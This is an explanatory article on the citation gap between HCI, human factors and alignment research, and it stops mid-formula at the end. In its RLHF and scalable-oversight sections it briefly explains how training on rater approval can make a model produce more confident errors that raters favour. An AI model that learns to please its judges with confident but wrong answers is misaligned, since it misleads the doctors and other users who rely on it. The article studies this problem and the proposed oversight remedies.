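# Why human-computer interaction research and machine-learning alignment research rarely cite each other

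## What do HCI, human factors and alignment research study?

Human-computer interaction (HCI), human factors and AI alignment research all study, among other things, how people direct machines and check their work. Human factors, the oldest of the three, studies how people work with machines, especially in aviation, industry and medicine. HCI studies how people use computers and how to design for them. Alignment research is a branch of machine learning that aims to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than the people overseeing them. Mostly after 2016, alignment researchers took up many questions that the two older fields had worked on for decades, but alignment papers and papers from those fields seldom cite each other.

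Suppose a doctor asks an AI system whether a patient can safely take two drugs together. The system answers yes, in a confident paragraph with four references. The doctor has time to open only one, and even reading all four might not settle the question, because the patient has a kidney condition that the trials may have excluded. She must still accept the answer, reject it or postpone the prescription.

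A human factors researcher would treat the doctor, the software, the clinic and the time pressure as one system. A typical study would put doctors in a simulated clinic, insert wrong answers into the software's output at a known rate, vary the workload and count how many errors the doctors miss. The findings might lead to a changed display, a rule about second checks or a training course.

An HCI researcher would more likely start from the exchange on the screen and ask whether the references or the confident wording change what the doctor does next. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of how people scrutinise AI answers in real conversations, summarises evidence from controlled experiments that access to sources may help people spot incorrect answers, but that citations can also raise trust when they support the answer poorly. Another HCI researcher would interview doctors instead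 of running an experiment, and might learn that they mostly use the system for something its designers never planned.

An alignment researcher would also consider that developers may train the system on the doctor's verdict. If doctors tend to approve confident errors, that training will make confident errors more common. So the researcher would look for a way to help a judge who knows less than the system reach a sound verdict, perhaps by having a second model criticize the first one's answer. The researcher would test this method on questions whose answers the experimenters know but the judges don't.

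### The three fields

The Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) has adopted a definition of human factors as both the science of how people interact with the other parts of a system and the profession that applies this science to design. HFES's *Other Definitions of Human Factors and Ergonomics* lists this definition alongside others from US agencies, which show the field's purpose more clearly. The Food and Drug Administration wants medical devices that people can operate safely in realistic conditions. The Transportation Research Board notes that engineers can design roads and vehicles but "cannot design the road user". Human factors researchers therefore measure what people can and cannot do, and fit equipment, procedures and staffing to those abilities and limits. They run laboratory experiments and simulations, break jobs down into steps and decisions, and investigate accidents.

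HCI has a wider scope and less definite boundaries. The University of Glasgow's *What's HCI?* reproduces the 1992 definition from SIGCHI, the HCI group of the computing society ACM, which covers the design, evaluation and implementation of interactive systems and "the study of the major phenomena surrounding them". ACM's *HCI*, the field's entry in a 2013 curriculum, adds cultural, social and organisational questions. An HCI paper may present an experiment, a working prototype, a set of design guidelines or an account of how one group of people lives with a technology. HCI also overlaps with human factors. NASA's definition, one of those HFES lists, counts HCI as part of human factors, and the main HCI conference still has "Human Factors" in its full name. But the two have been largely separate research communities since the 1980s.

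Alignment researchers mostly work on the model. They study how to turn human judgements into a training signal, how to tell whether a model has learned the intended goal or something that merely resembled it during training, and how to supervise a model on work that people struggle to assess. They typically train or prompt models and report benchmark scores, though some papers are purely theoretical. They produce training methods, tests and protocols for supervision. Many of these papers involve people, but in a narrow role. *SPEAR* (2026), which argues for joining the two traditions, notes that alignment work often reduces the human role to "labels, rankings, demonstrations, or evaluations".

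The word "alignment" covers several distinct aims, as *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) points out, and "AI safety" is an even broader term. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 mainly peer-reviewed safety papers and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, a reliability problem that has little to do with a model's goals.

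### Where they publish

The main HCI venue is CHI, the ACM Conference on Human Factors in Computing Systems, which expected more than 4,000 submissions for 2026. The organisers sort them among sixteen subject committees, described in CHI's *Selecting a Subcommittee*. One of these, Understanding People, takes papers whose main contribution is knowledge of people rather than of a system, and has separate reviewers for statistical, qualitative and mixed methods. It welcomes interview studies even if their findings may not generalise. CSCW, the conference on Computer-Supported Cooperative Work and Social Computing, publishes research on groups, organisations and communities. Its *Call for Papers* for 2026 excludes work on a single user collaborating with any number of AI agents, so a paper about the doctor alone with her AI system would have to go elsewhere.

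*Human Factors*, the journal of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES), covers trust in automation, compliance and reliance, and supervisory control (one person overseeing a largely automatic process), as well as pilot fatigue and slips and falls (HFES, *Examples of Topics Covered in HUMAN FACTORS*). A typical title in researchr's listing for the journal is about the decline in drivers' vigilance when they use four partially automated driving systems on real roads. The journal accepts about 15% of submissions, and HFES's *Information for Authors* (2025) requires every paper to include a discussion of its practical implications.

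NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR are the three large general conferences in machine learning. They publish technical papers on algorithms, theory, datasets and benchmarks, including papers on alignment. None of them excludes research on people. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* includes "Human interaction in AI systems" as one of twenty-one topics, and ICML lists human-in-the-loop evaluation. ICLR's list for 2027, which is explicitly incomplete, puts safety under "societal considerations" and has no entry for human interaction. These conferences arguably differ from CHI more in their standard of proof than in their choice of topics. ICML wants all claims to rest on "reproducible experiments and/or sound theoretical analysis", and an interview study of twelve doctors, which would be ordinary at CHI, fits that description poorly.

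Much alignment research appears first, or only, outside the conferences. Researchers post papers to arXiv, a preprint server without peer review, and write on the discussion sites LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh call these sites central platforms for certain communities, but left them out of their own review. The Forum opened in 2018. About three years later, several hundred researchers had contributed some two thousand posts and nine thousand comments, according to the AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. Its founders, quoted in the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum*, say that two decades earlier they might have built up a conference or a journal, but that they expected an online forum to provide faster and more comprehensive peer review.

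Two conferences fall between HCI and alignment research. FAccT, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, invites algorithmic, human-centred, legal and philosophical work, and names the evaluation of AI systems as a focus area. AIES, the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society that ACM runs with the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, publishes a similar mix. Some researchers also organise events in both fields. *Human-AI Interaction Alignment* (2025) came from a group that ran an alignment workshop at ICLR and a special-interest meeting at CHI that year.

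### Learning from human judgement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that score well on a reward learned from people's judgements. People first see two answers to the same request and pick the better one, many thousands of times over. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It assigns each answer a score r, and the standard assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

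P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

If the two answers have equal scores, A has an even chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Finally, the developers adjust the original model so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for changing it too much. This procedure does not check whether an answer is true, so training rewards errors that raters consistently like. The layout of the raters' screen can matter too, and Shi (2026), in *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment*, objects that researchers often treat it as an implementation detail.

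RLHF can therefore go wrong wherever raters cannot tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let people judge AI work that they could not reliably check unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of it. In 2016 Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight, where the main constraint is people's time. In 2022 Bowman and colleagues wrote of "supervising systems that potentially outperform us", where the concern is that people lack the ability to judge the work.

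Researchers have proposed several remedies. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) mentions giving the weaker overseer more computing power, and having capable systems debate each other so that one might expose a false claim the judge would have missed. It warns that both methods may fail to scale to superhuman systems. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to more capable models, and so on. It also describes weak-to-strong generalisation, where researchers train a strong model on a weaker model's labels and test whether it outperforms the weaker model. The weak model stands in for the human supervisor, so the experiment needs no human participants. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, as of October 2026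 there was no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

### Trust, reliance and what a test measures

Trust is an attitude, and reliance is what a person does with a machine's advice. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on explainable AI, takes the distinction from Lee and See, whose work on trust in automation is a standard reference in human factors. Researchers have to ask about trust, usually with a questionnaire, whereas they can watch reliance directly. The two come apart easily. People may accept advice despite reservations about the system, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, and a doctor who thinks well of the software may still look everything up. One measure of reliance, weight of advice, compares a person's estimate before and after the advice:

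weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the advice they receive. Someone who values a house at 200,000, hears 240,000 from an AI system and settles on 230,000 has a weight of advice of 0.75. A weight of zero means the advice did not change their estimate, and a weight of one means they adopted it outright. The measure does not show whether the person was wise to move. If the house is worth 200,000, moving was a case of overreliance, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong.

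A test has construct validity if it measures what its users say it measures. The term comes from psychological testing, where the construct (the thing being measured) is often a trait that nobody can observe directly. Two doctors might each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from a system that is right on 80 of them. Each doctor accepts the system's answer 80 times. The first accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, and so gets all 100 questions correct. The second accepts 60 right answers and all 20 wrong ones, and gets 60 correct. A study that counted only agreement would give them the same score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that a person may agree with an AI only because they would have given the same answer without it. To measure appropriate reliance, researchers therefore need to know at least whether the advice was right and what the person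 would have answered alone.

AI benchmarks raise the same difficulty. A high score on medical exam questions shows that a model can answer them, but not that doctors who use it treat patients better. Testing whether they do requires a human study, which collects data directly from people. Recruiting participants is not enough on its own. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), which draws on interviews with experts, uses the term "human-washing" for the superficial inclusion of human subjects to make a result look valid.

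### What counts as a reinvention

A result is a reinvention if it repeats an earlier published one, does not cite it and adds little to it. "Published" has to include preprints and public forum posts, since some alignment work appears nowhere else. A missing citation is easy to establish, but repetition takes more judgement. The two studies should have asked the same question in comparable conditions and found the same thing, and a shared theme or word is not enough. Whether the later work adds little is the criterion most open to dispute.

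In a hypothetical experiment from the 1990s, pilots miss more instrument faults when an automated aid fails to flag them. An alignment paper from the 2020s, which does not mention the experiment, shows that raters miss more errors in a text when an AI assistant fails to flag them. If the paper shows nothing more, it is a reinvention. If it also shows that the effect grows as the assistant becomes more capable, it is an independent extension. The omission is still poor scholarship, but the paper adds a finding that the pilot experiment could not have produced. If the paper instead studies one model supervising another, with no person involved, findings about pilots' attention have no clear bearing on it, and leaving them out is justified neglect.

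Calling something a reinvention implies nothing about the researchers' motives, and a finding is somewhat more credible when two groups reach it independently. Deliberate replication differs from reinvention because it names the work it repeats. The journal *Human Factors* has a submission category for replications, and HFES asks applicants to identify the original study and explain why it deserves repeating.

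Venues on both sides expect authors to know earlier work. ICML asks them to acknowledge relevant prior research and differentiate their own from it, and CHI's *Papers* states that organisers may reject a submission without review if it is clearly not situated in relevant literature. Neither rule specifies which fields' literature counts as relevant. CSCW asks more specifically whether a paper builds on, discusses or cites earlier CSCW work.

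## How rarely do the two fields cite each other?

No published study appears to have counted citations between HCI venues and alignment papers. Citation counts for neighbouring fields, along with studies of co-authorship or similar wording, make it plausible that the two literatures seldom cite each other, but this evidence is indirect.

The closest thing to a direct count is CMLab's *citation summary*, a set of online charts from 2016. It covers several dozen computer science conferences, including CHI and NeurIPS (then called NIPS), and shows the 25 venues with which each exchanged the most citations. But the data end around 2015, before most alignment research was published. Even an up-to-date version would be only a rough measure, because most NeurIPS papers have nothing to do with alignment.

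### What a direct count would involve

In *The use of information behaviour research in human-computer interaction*, Jamali and Nabavi counted how often HCI articles cited research on how people look for and use information, a field called information behaviour. They searched the 880,533 references in 21,720 HCI articles from 2011 to 2020. Only 0.5% of the references were to information behaviour research, but 11.2% of the articles cited at least one piece of it. The average article had about 41 references, so a single citation to the neighbouring field, which might be all an article needed, would barely affect the total. "Alignment papers rarely cite HCI" could likewise be a claim about references or about papers, and the two percentages could differ twentyfold. Jamali and Nabavi also sorted a random sample of 400 citations by purpose, separating those that applied the earlier work from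 perfunctory mentions.

The hard part of counting citations between HCI and alignment would be deciding which papers belong to each field. HCI has recognisable venues, and *HCI Papers Cite HCI Papers, Increasingly So* (Chen, 2024) lists 43 of them, drawn from the conferences that SIGCHI sponsors and Google Scholar's ranking of HCI publications. The list omits the journal *Human Factors*, so a count based on this list alone would miss much of the older research on automation.

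Alignment research has no venues of its own, so its papers can't be collected by venue. For *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) instead added work from 35 laboratories and individual researchers to their earlier review of safety papers, for a total of 1,780 papers. However, safety is a broader category than alignment, and the collection excludes forum posts.

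Even so, someone could fairly easily match the reference lists of those 1,780 papers against Chen's venues. For *Position* (2024), a review of research on alignment between people and AI, researchers retrieved an even larger set of 34,190 papers from HCI, language-processing and machine-learning venues, covering 2019 to January 2024. They used the papers to build a conceptual framework and did not trace who cited whom.

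### How insular are research fields in general?

A low citation rate means little without a comparison, because most fields mainly cite themselves. In *How Does Research Evolve?*, Muntakim, Khan and colleagues (2026) provide one from three closely related fields: natural language processing (NLP), machine learning and computer vision. Their corpus holds 32,559 papers from 2015 to 2024, with NeurIPS representing all of machine learning. They obtained reference lists for 21,633 papers and kept only the references to other papers in the corpus, which left 138,049 citations. For each pair of fields, they divided the observed number of citations by the number expected if authors chose papers from the corpus at random. A result of 1 means that one field cites another as often as chance predicts.

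From 2022 to 2024, NLP, machine learning and vision papers each cited their own field about twice as often as expected by chance (1.99, 2.26 and 2.12 times, respectively). Vision papers cited NLP papers at only 0.11 times the chance rate. NLP papers make up 41.3% of the corpus, so if citations were random, about 41 of every 100 citations from vision papers would have gone to NLP. Only four to five did, while about 32 went to machine learning and 64 to vision.

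Researchers in HCI and alignment often use the same kinds of neural network. But a low overall rate of citation between the two fields would not be unusual, so it would not be enough to prove an abnormal divide. A better test would compare papers from both fields on the same question, such as how well people catch errors in a machine's advice.

When fields share a question, work from one can be widely cited in others, as research on trust in AI shows. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (Benk, Kerstan and colleagues, 2023) analysed 1,156 studies from 2000 to 2023. Of these, 25.9% cite Lee and See's 2004 article on trust in automation, and 10.0% cite Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 review of how people use, misuse and disuse automated systems. Both articles appeared in the journal *Human Factors*. Most of the ten works that the studies cite most often come from human factors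 research, but only 34 of the studies themselves do, compared with 171 from HCI.

Benk and colleagues also mapped which journals and conferences tend to appear in the same reference lists. Human factors journals formed one cluster, management journals another, and computing conferences such as CHI and FAccT a third. So authors in different fields shared a few classics but otherwise cited different work.

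This does not show what alignment authors read. The review included only studies that measured human participants' trust, and excluded simulations and studies of reliance alone. Many papers on scalable oversight would fail those criteria. But nearly three quarters of the studies on trust in AI do not cite Lee and See, so the same omission in a single alignment paper is not unusual and should be interpreted with some caution.

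### Who cites HCI research?

Chen measured only how often other fields cite HCI. The study covers papers published from 2010 to 2020 at CHI, CSCW and UIST, a conference on new interface technology. In January 2023 Chen collected every citation of these papers that the database Lens.org returned, checked whether the citing paper's venue was among the 43, and compared the number of citations from outside and inside HCI.

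More recent HCI papers received a smaller proportion of their citations from outside the field. Older papers have had longer to reach readers in other fields, so Chen repeated the analysis with only the citations from each paper's first five years, and the trend remained. Chen then grouped the citations by the year in which they were made, and again found that the proportion from outside fell from 2015 onwards. Chen presents the results as graphs without stating the ratios, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

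This is the best evidence that a growing share of citations to HCI research comes from within HCI, but it reveals little about alignment. Chen's method puts every outside citation into one category, whether it comes from an alignment paper or a hospital journal. Citations from *Human Factors* and FAccT also count as outside. So do citations from HCI workshops missing from the list, which Chen notes makes the outside share look larger than it is. The data also stop two months after the release of ChatGPT, before much of the research on aligning chatbots existed.

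*The Evolution of IJHCS and CHI* (2019) had already found that CHI papers draw citations mainly from CHI and its sister conferences. Chen adds the trend and offers two explanations for it that involve no loss of influence. First, HCI venues may have become more interdisciplinary, so a machine-learning researcher who once cited CHI papers from a machine-learning conference might now publish at an HCI conference, where the same citation would count as internal. Second, HCI may have grown faster than the fields that cite it.

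*Past, Present, and Future of Citation Practices in HCI* (Oppenlaender, 2025) examined 11,542 CHI articles and found that the conference had grown almost linearly since 2005, apart from the pandemic years, and passed 1,000 articles in 2024. Reference lists have also lengthened every year since CHI lifted its page limit in 2016. If that trend continues, the average CHI article in 2030 will have almost 130 references.

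The share of citations to HCI research that come from outside the field can fall even while their number grows. Suppose HCI papers and outside papers each cite HCI research 100 times in one year. Some years later, there are twice as many HCI papers, their reference lists are 50% longer, and they cite HCI research 300 times. If outside citations double to 200 over the same period, their share still falls from 50% to 40%.

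But growth is a less convincing explanation in the case of machine learning. Feng, Li and colleagues plotted the number of papers at CHI and NeurIPS from 2001 to 2021 in *A 20-Year Analysis of the Intersection of HCI and AI Research*, a student-scale project at the University of Washington. CHI grew steadily, while NeurIPS began to grow much faster from about 2016. If machine-learning papers had kept citing HCI at the old rate, their total citations to HCI should have risen quickly too. Whether they did is unknown, because Chen did not separate machine learning from the other outside fields.

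Feng and colleagues mainly studied how similar the papers were in content. They used SciBERT, a language model trained on scientific text, to turn each of about 14,000 papers into a list of numbers, and measured how closely the lists for CHI and NeurIPS papers matched. Recent CHI papers resembled NeurIPS papers more than older CHI papers did, but NeurIPS papers showed no comparable shift towards CHI. Feng and colleagues concluded that AI research influences HCI more than the reverse.

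That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. CHI authors could have begun writing about neural networks because the products they study began to use them, without reading any NeurIPS papers. The write-up also describes the method inconsistently, as comparing titles in one place and abstracts in another. The convergence is still of some interest alongside Chen's result. If the two fields' subjects were becoming more similar while outsiders cited HCI proportionately less, a difference in subject matter would be a weaker explanation for the gap. But the two studies use different papers and measures, so they are not enough to settle this.

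### Citation diversity in language research

Much alignment research now deals with language models, which makes NLP a useful neighbour to examine. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, analysed about 77,000 NLP papers, with 3.1 million citations from them and 1.8 million to them. An automatic classifier, accurate 86% of the time, had assigned each paper in the database to one or more of 23 broad fields. To summarise how widely NLP authors cite, Wahle and colleagues defined a citation field diversity index:

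CFDI = 1 − Σ p_f²

Here p_f is the share of citations that go to field f, and the sum runs over all 23 fields. The index equals the probability that two citations drawn at random go to different fields. It is 0 if every citation goes to one field, and about 0.96 if all 23 receive equal shares.

Of all citations from NLP papers, 81.8% go to computer science, 7.6% to linguistics, 2.8% to mathematics, 2.6% to psychology and 1.0% to sociology. That gives

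1 − (0.818² + 0.076² + 0.028² + 0.026² + 0.010²) ≈ 1 − 0.676 ≈ 0.32.

The other eighteen fields share the remaining 4.2%, too little to change the index's second decimal place. Computer science alone contributes 0.669 of the 0.676, so the index in practice measures how much that field dominates.

Wahle and colleagues' headline finding is that NLP's diversity fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but the body of the paper gives 0.31 only for incoming citations, those that NLP papers receive. It also reports an overall value of 0.57 for outgoing citations, though the shares above do not give that value.

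The direction of the change is much more certain. About 54% of NLP's outgoing citations went to computer science in 1990, rising to 83% by 2020. The share going to other NLP papers rose from 5% in 1980 to 40% in 2020. However, NLP was a tiny field in 1980, with little work of its own to cite, and by 2022 its self-citation rate had only reached the average for the 23 fields.

The index has a more basic defect as a measure of the divide between HCI and alignment, because it counts HCI as part of computer science. If NLP authors moved a tenth of all their citations from machine learning to HCI, the index would stay at 0.32 despite the large intellectual change. If HCI counted as a separate field, the same move would raise the index to about 0.47. Wahle and colleagues do divide computer science into subfields for some purposes. They report that 11.1% of NLP's computer science citations go to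 machine learning and 11.5% to information retrieval (the study of search), but their text gives no share for HCI.

Citations to psychology are slightly better evidence, because human factors research draws heavily on that field. NLP's share is 2.6%, which is rising but still 5.0 percentage points below the average for the 23 fields. This fits the suspicion that researchers who build language systems make little use of research on people. But the NLP average is a poor guide to any one specialty, because specialties differ so much. Papers on machine translation direct 65.7% of their citations to other translation papers, compared with 6.1% for papers on ethics, and alignment papers could fall anywhere in that range.

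### The gap between AI safety and AI ethics

Two further studies do examine safety research, but they compare it with AI ethics rather than HCI. AI ethics deals with matters such as fairness, accountability and the present harms of AI systems.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, including NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, FAccT and AIES but no HCI venue. They then used keyword lists, followed by a language model, to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics. They labelled a paper pure safety or pure ethics if it matched keywords from only one list, and mixed otherwise. They labelled authors the same way, based on all their papers in the set, and built a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

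Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations were between two safety authors or two ethics authors. If authors whose work falls entirely on one side had chosen their partners at random, the figure would have been about 50%, given the sizes of the two groups. The separation is therefore real, but the 83.1% excludes collaborations involving mixed authors, who make up 51.0% of the network. The in-group rates that Roytburg and Miller also report, 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors, show this exclusion. For every 100 collaborations across the divide, those rates imply about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. In-group collaborations then make up 491 of 591, or 83.1%, only if every collaboration involving a mixed author is left out.

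Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the groups is fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. But when they shuffled the labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration comes from a few prolific people who connect almost everyone, rather than from the division between safety and ethics. Their measure of distance is stronger evidence that the groups are separate. Within five co-authorship steps, 16.9% of safety-ethics pairs are connected, compared with an expected 21.5%.

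The researchers measured co-authorship instead of citation because they consider citations a noisy sign of engagement. This suits a study of social separation. But people can cite each other for decades without writing a paper together, so co-authorship does not capture the influence of one group's papers on the other's, as the researchers acknowledge.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh come closer to measuring citation. They compared their 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers, the complete proceedings of FAccT and AIES since 2018. A language model read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. 95.4% of the papers scored below 3 on both and were counted as disengaged. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much engagement, 59 engaged with the other field and connected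 its concerns to their own, and 32 attacked the other field's position.

A paper that cites the other field in passing scores 2 for engagement and can still count as disengaged, so 95.4% is not the proportion of papers that ignore the other field. The model separately recorded whether each paper referred to the other field at all. The gap is smaller by this measure, since 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers never did. Two in five safety papers therefore mention ethics research, but very few discuss it.

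The scores are only moderately reliable. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. Kappa was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. The researchers then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, and changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these higher values partly reflect how persuasive the model's explanations were.

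Some of the disengagement is also reasonable. About a fifth of the disengaged papers address robustness and resistance to attack, and about an eighth address noisy data and outliers. A paper on outlier detection may have no reason to discuss ethics research or HCI. A fairer test would again start from papers on a common subject.

How far these findings apply to HCI is debatable. FAccT and AIES lie between HCI and alignment, and they publish more research on people than the large machine-learning conferences do. If most safety papers never refer to the field those two conferences represent, they probably don't cite CHI, which is further away, much more often. But safety and ethics are divided partly by an open dispute over which risks deserve attention, and HCI and alignment don't seem to have a dispute that intense. Its absence could make citation easier, but it could also give each field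 less reason to notice the other, since people who attack a rival's position usually have to cite it.

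## Why did the fields grow apart, and what keeps them apart?

The distance between AI and HCI is older than alignment research. Grudin (2009), in *AI and HCI*, traced it to the 1950s and found it puzzling, because both fields study computing and intelligent behaviour, and both claim Allen Newell and Herbert Simon as founders. Grudin had spent years as an HCI specialist in AI groups at companies and universities.

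### Rivalry between AI and HCI

AI's founders set out to build a rival to human intelligence, most of them without studying people. John McCarthy, who introduced the term "artificial intelligence", later wrote that the aim was "to get away from studying human behavior". Many of the founders were mathematicians and favoured problems with exact rules, such as chess and theorem proving. HCI came out of psychology, and its researchers hold that nobody can design a complex interface from formal rules alone, so designers have to test it with people, preferably early and often.

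The fields also worked to different timetables. Governments paid for most AI research and could wait years for results, though they eventually lost patience. CHI attracted companies that made mass-market products and wanted improvements soon. AI programs needed expensive machines, while CHI researchers concentrated on technology cheap enough to spread widely.

AI researchers' forecasts widened the gap. In 1970 Marvin Minsky of MIT predicted in *Life* magazine that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist within three to eight years. Anyone who believed this had little reason to work on screen layouts or command names, since intelligent machines would soon take care of such things. In the 1980s AI researchers regularly announced that speech and language would soon be the main way to communicate with computers, which implied that research on other interfaces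 was largely pointless. Chatbots made conversation with computers ordinary some forty years later. J. C. R. Licklider, the psychologist whose government office funded much of the early AI research in the US, had allowed for such a delay. In 1960 he suggested that people might work in partnership with computers for 15 years before intelligent machines arrived, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

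Grudin also argues that the two fields competed for money and students, so HCI did well when AI did badly. The British government's Lighthill Report of 1973 was so negative about AI that UK funding for it almost disappeared. In 1975, the US ended its large speech-understanding programme. Over the following years, influential HCI laboratories formed at Xerox PARC, IBM, Bell Labs and elsewhere. AI recovered in the 1980s, when a Japanese programme alarmed Western governments, and then collapsed again. Attendance at the main American AI conference fell from at least 4,000 in 1988 to under 2,000 in 1991. Many computer science departments hired their first HCI staff during the 1990s.

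But some of Grudin's evidence doesn't fit this pattern. SIGCHI formed in 1982, just as AI funding was picking up. The success of the Macintosh gave CHI its great boost in 1985, in the middle of an AI boom. In the lean years after 1990, AI researchers who had lost military funding obtained much of the budget of a government programme meant for human interaction. HCI hasn't shrunk during the recent AI boom either, as CHI passed 1,000 articles a year in 2024. Competition for money probably did some damage at the time, but it is a weak explanation for the divide today.

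Disagreement over what counts as a good system may have lasted longer. In *User Interface Goals, AI Opportunities*, an opinion piece in the same magazine issue as Grudin's history, Lieberman (2009) complained that HCI researchers saw AI as unreliable and AI researchers saw interfaces as cosmetic. Each opinion helped confirm the other. AI researchers who cared mainly about a learning algorithm would build an interface hastily, people would struggle with it in tests, and the testers would conclude that the AI itself was a bad idea.

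Lieberman also thought standard HCI tests were unfair to AI. A system that learns from its user may need time to become useful, so a short comparison between two interfaces puts it at a disadvantage. If the system adapts to each person, it is also difficult to compare one person's performance with another's. Lieberman recommended longer studies, which would have made testing AI systems even slower and more expensive.

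### HCI's split from human factors

Meanwhile HCI had separated from human factors, the field with the longest record of studying people who supervise machines. In *Three Faces of Human–Computer Interaction*, Grudin (2005) writes that early human factors work focused on people who had no choice about the machines they used. Employers gave pilots their planes and assembly-line workers their equipment, and trained them if necessary. CHI researchers came to focus on people who could choose whether to use a program, such as the owners of home computers.

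The Human Factors Society and SIGCHI organised the first CHI conference together in 1983. Psychologists and human factors engineers made up most of the audience, and few computer scientists came. After the Macintosh succeeded, computer scientists came in large numbers, and the two communities grew apart over the rest of the decade.

Their methods also diverged. A typical human factors study trained its participants, ran a controlled experiment and used statistics to find small but significant effects. CHI researchers more often watched a handful of people try a system for the first time and looked for major problems. Both approaches suit their purposes. A slight rise in missed warnings matters in a control room that runs all year, while the designer of a shopping site mainly needs to know whether customers can find the checkout.

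During the 1980s few people used AI by choice, and governments were among its main customers. The US and UK governments therefore funded a good deal of human factors research on speech systems and expert systems (programs that apply specialists' rules), but this research mostly failed to increase the systems' use. Many human factors researchers attended the first Intelligent User Interfaces conference in 1993, which might have kept them in contact with both AI and HCI. But when the conference resumed in 1997, it shifted towards AI and away from human factors, and drew no closer to CHI.

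As a result, an alignment researcher who wants to learn what is known about people checking machines has to search at least two literatures. Human factors may well be the more useful one for some purposes, because the raters whose judgements train a chatbot are hired to do a job with equipment that someone else chose. In this respect they resemble Grudin's operators more than his home computer owners. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an opinion piece in an ACM magazine, observes that human factors "has largely taken a separate path" from HCI and urges designers of AI systems to use both.

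### Alignment's separate institutions

In 2009 Grudin expected AI and HCI to come together because falling costs let ordinary computers run AI software. Many HCI researchers did take up AI, but much of alignment research developed in institutions that neither field had built.

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes a community that formed from the early 2000s around the risk that AI could cause human extinction. The community drew on effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and on longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the distant future. The paper calls it an epistemic community, meaning its members share values and methods of producing knowledge, and examines four of its activities: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions.

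Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imagined computer science student who joins a university club, reads *Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom's 2014 book about the dangers of advanced AI), takes a job building language models and reads safety papers on the community's forums in the evenings. Nothing on this path would lead the student to CHI or to a human factors department. But they deliberately left neighbouring communities out of their analysis, so they show how the alignment community sustains itself rather than how much contact it has with others.

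Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a piece of journalism based on interviews, describes some of the history. Modern alignment research grew from the work of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute about 25 years ago. Until quite recently, most academics dismissed the subject as "very fringe", according to David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal. Researchers increasingly worked for AI companies, which had the largest models, or for non-profits funded by donors close to effective altruism. One of these donors, Coefficient Giving, which is also Transformer's main funder, has put more than $205 million into work related to transformative AI since January 2024.

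Alignment researchers could find training, money, colleagues and readers without going through an academic department or conference, which distanced them from academic research in general. Even researchers in natural language processing, which has far more in common with alignment than HCI does, complain that newcomers who study the internal workings of language models "reinvent" or "rediscover" their methods. Working outside universities was a smaller difference and need not have cut alignment researchers off from HCI, since company laboratories did much to create CHI.

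Some of that distance is now disappearing. Safety has become a popular subject in computer science departments, and applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced alignment researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. This may not bring alignment closer to HCI, because a student in a computer science department can avoid ever taking a course on research with human participants.

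### Why do so few technical researchers study people?

*Studying People to Study AI* offers the most direct evidence of what researchers see as the obstacles. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17. They recruited mainly from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Among the survey respondents, 32 gave their main area as technical, 26 as sociotechnical (which included HCI and psychology), 25 as governance, and 10 as philosophy or ethical theory.

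The survey described four risks: the loss of programming skills, the decline of smaller languages, biased decisions in courts, hospitals and hiring, and human extinction caused by AI. For each risk, participants rated the usefulness of several research methods from 1 to 5. Some methods involved people, such as testing a new feature with users, and others did not, such as building an automated benchmark. Bo and colleagues then modelled the difference between the two kinds of rating. For technical and sociotechnical researchers, their results amount to

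human minus non-human = 0.74 − 0.38 (low risk) − 0.33 (future risk) − 0.32 (technical researcher),

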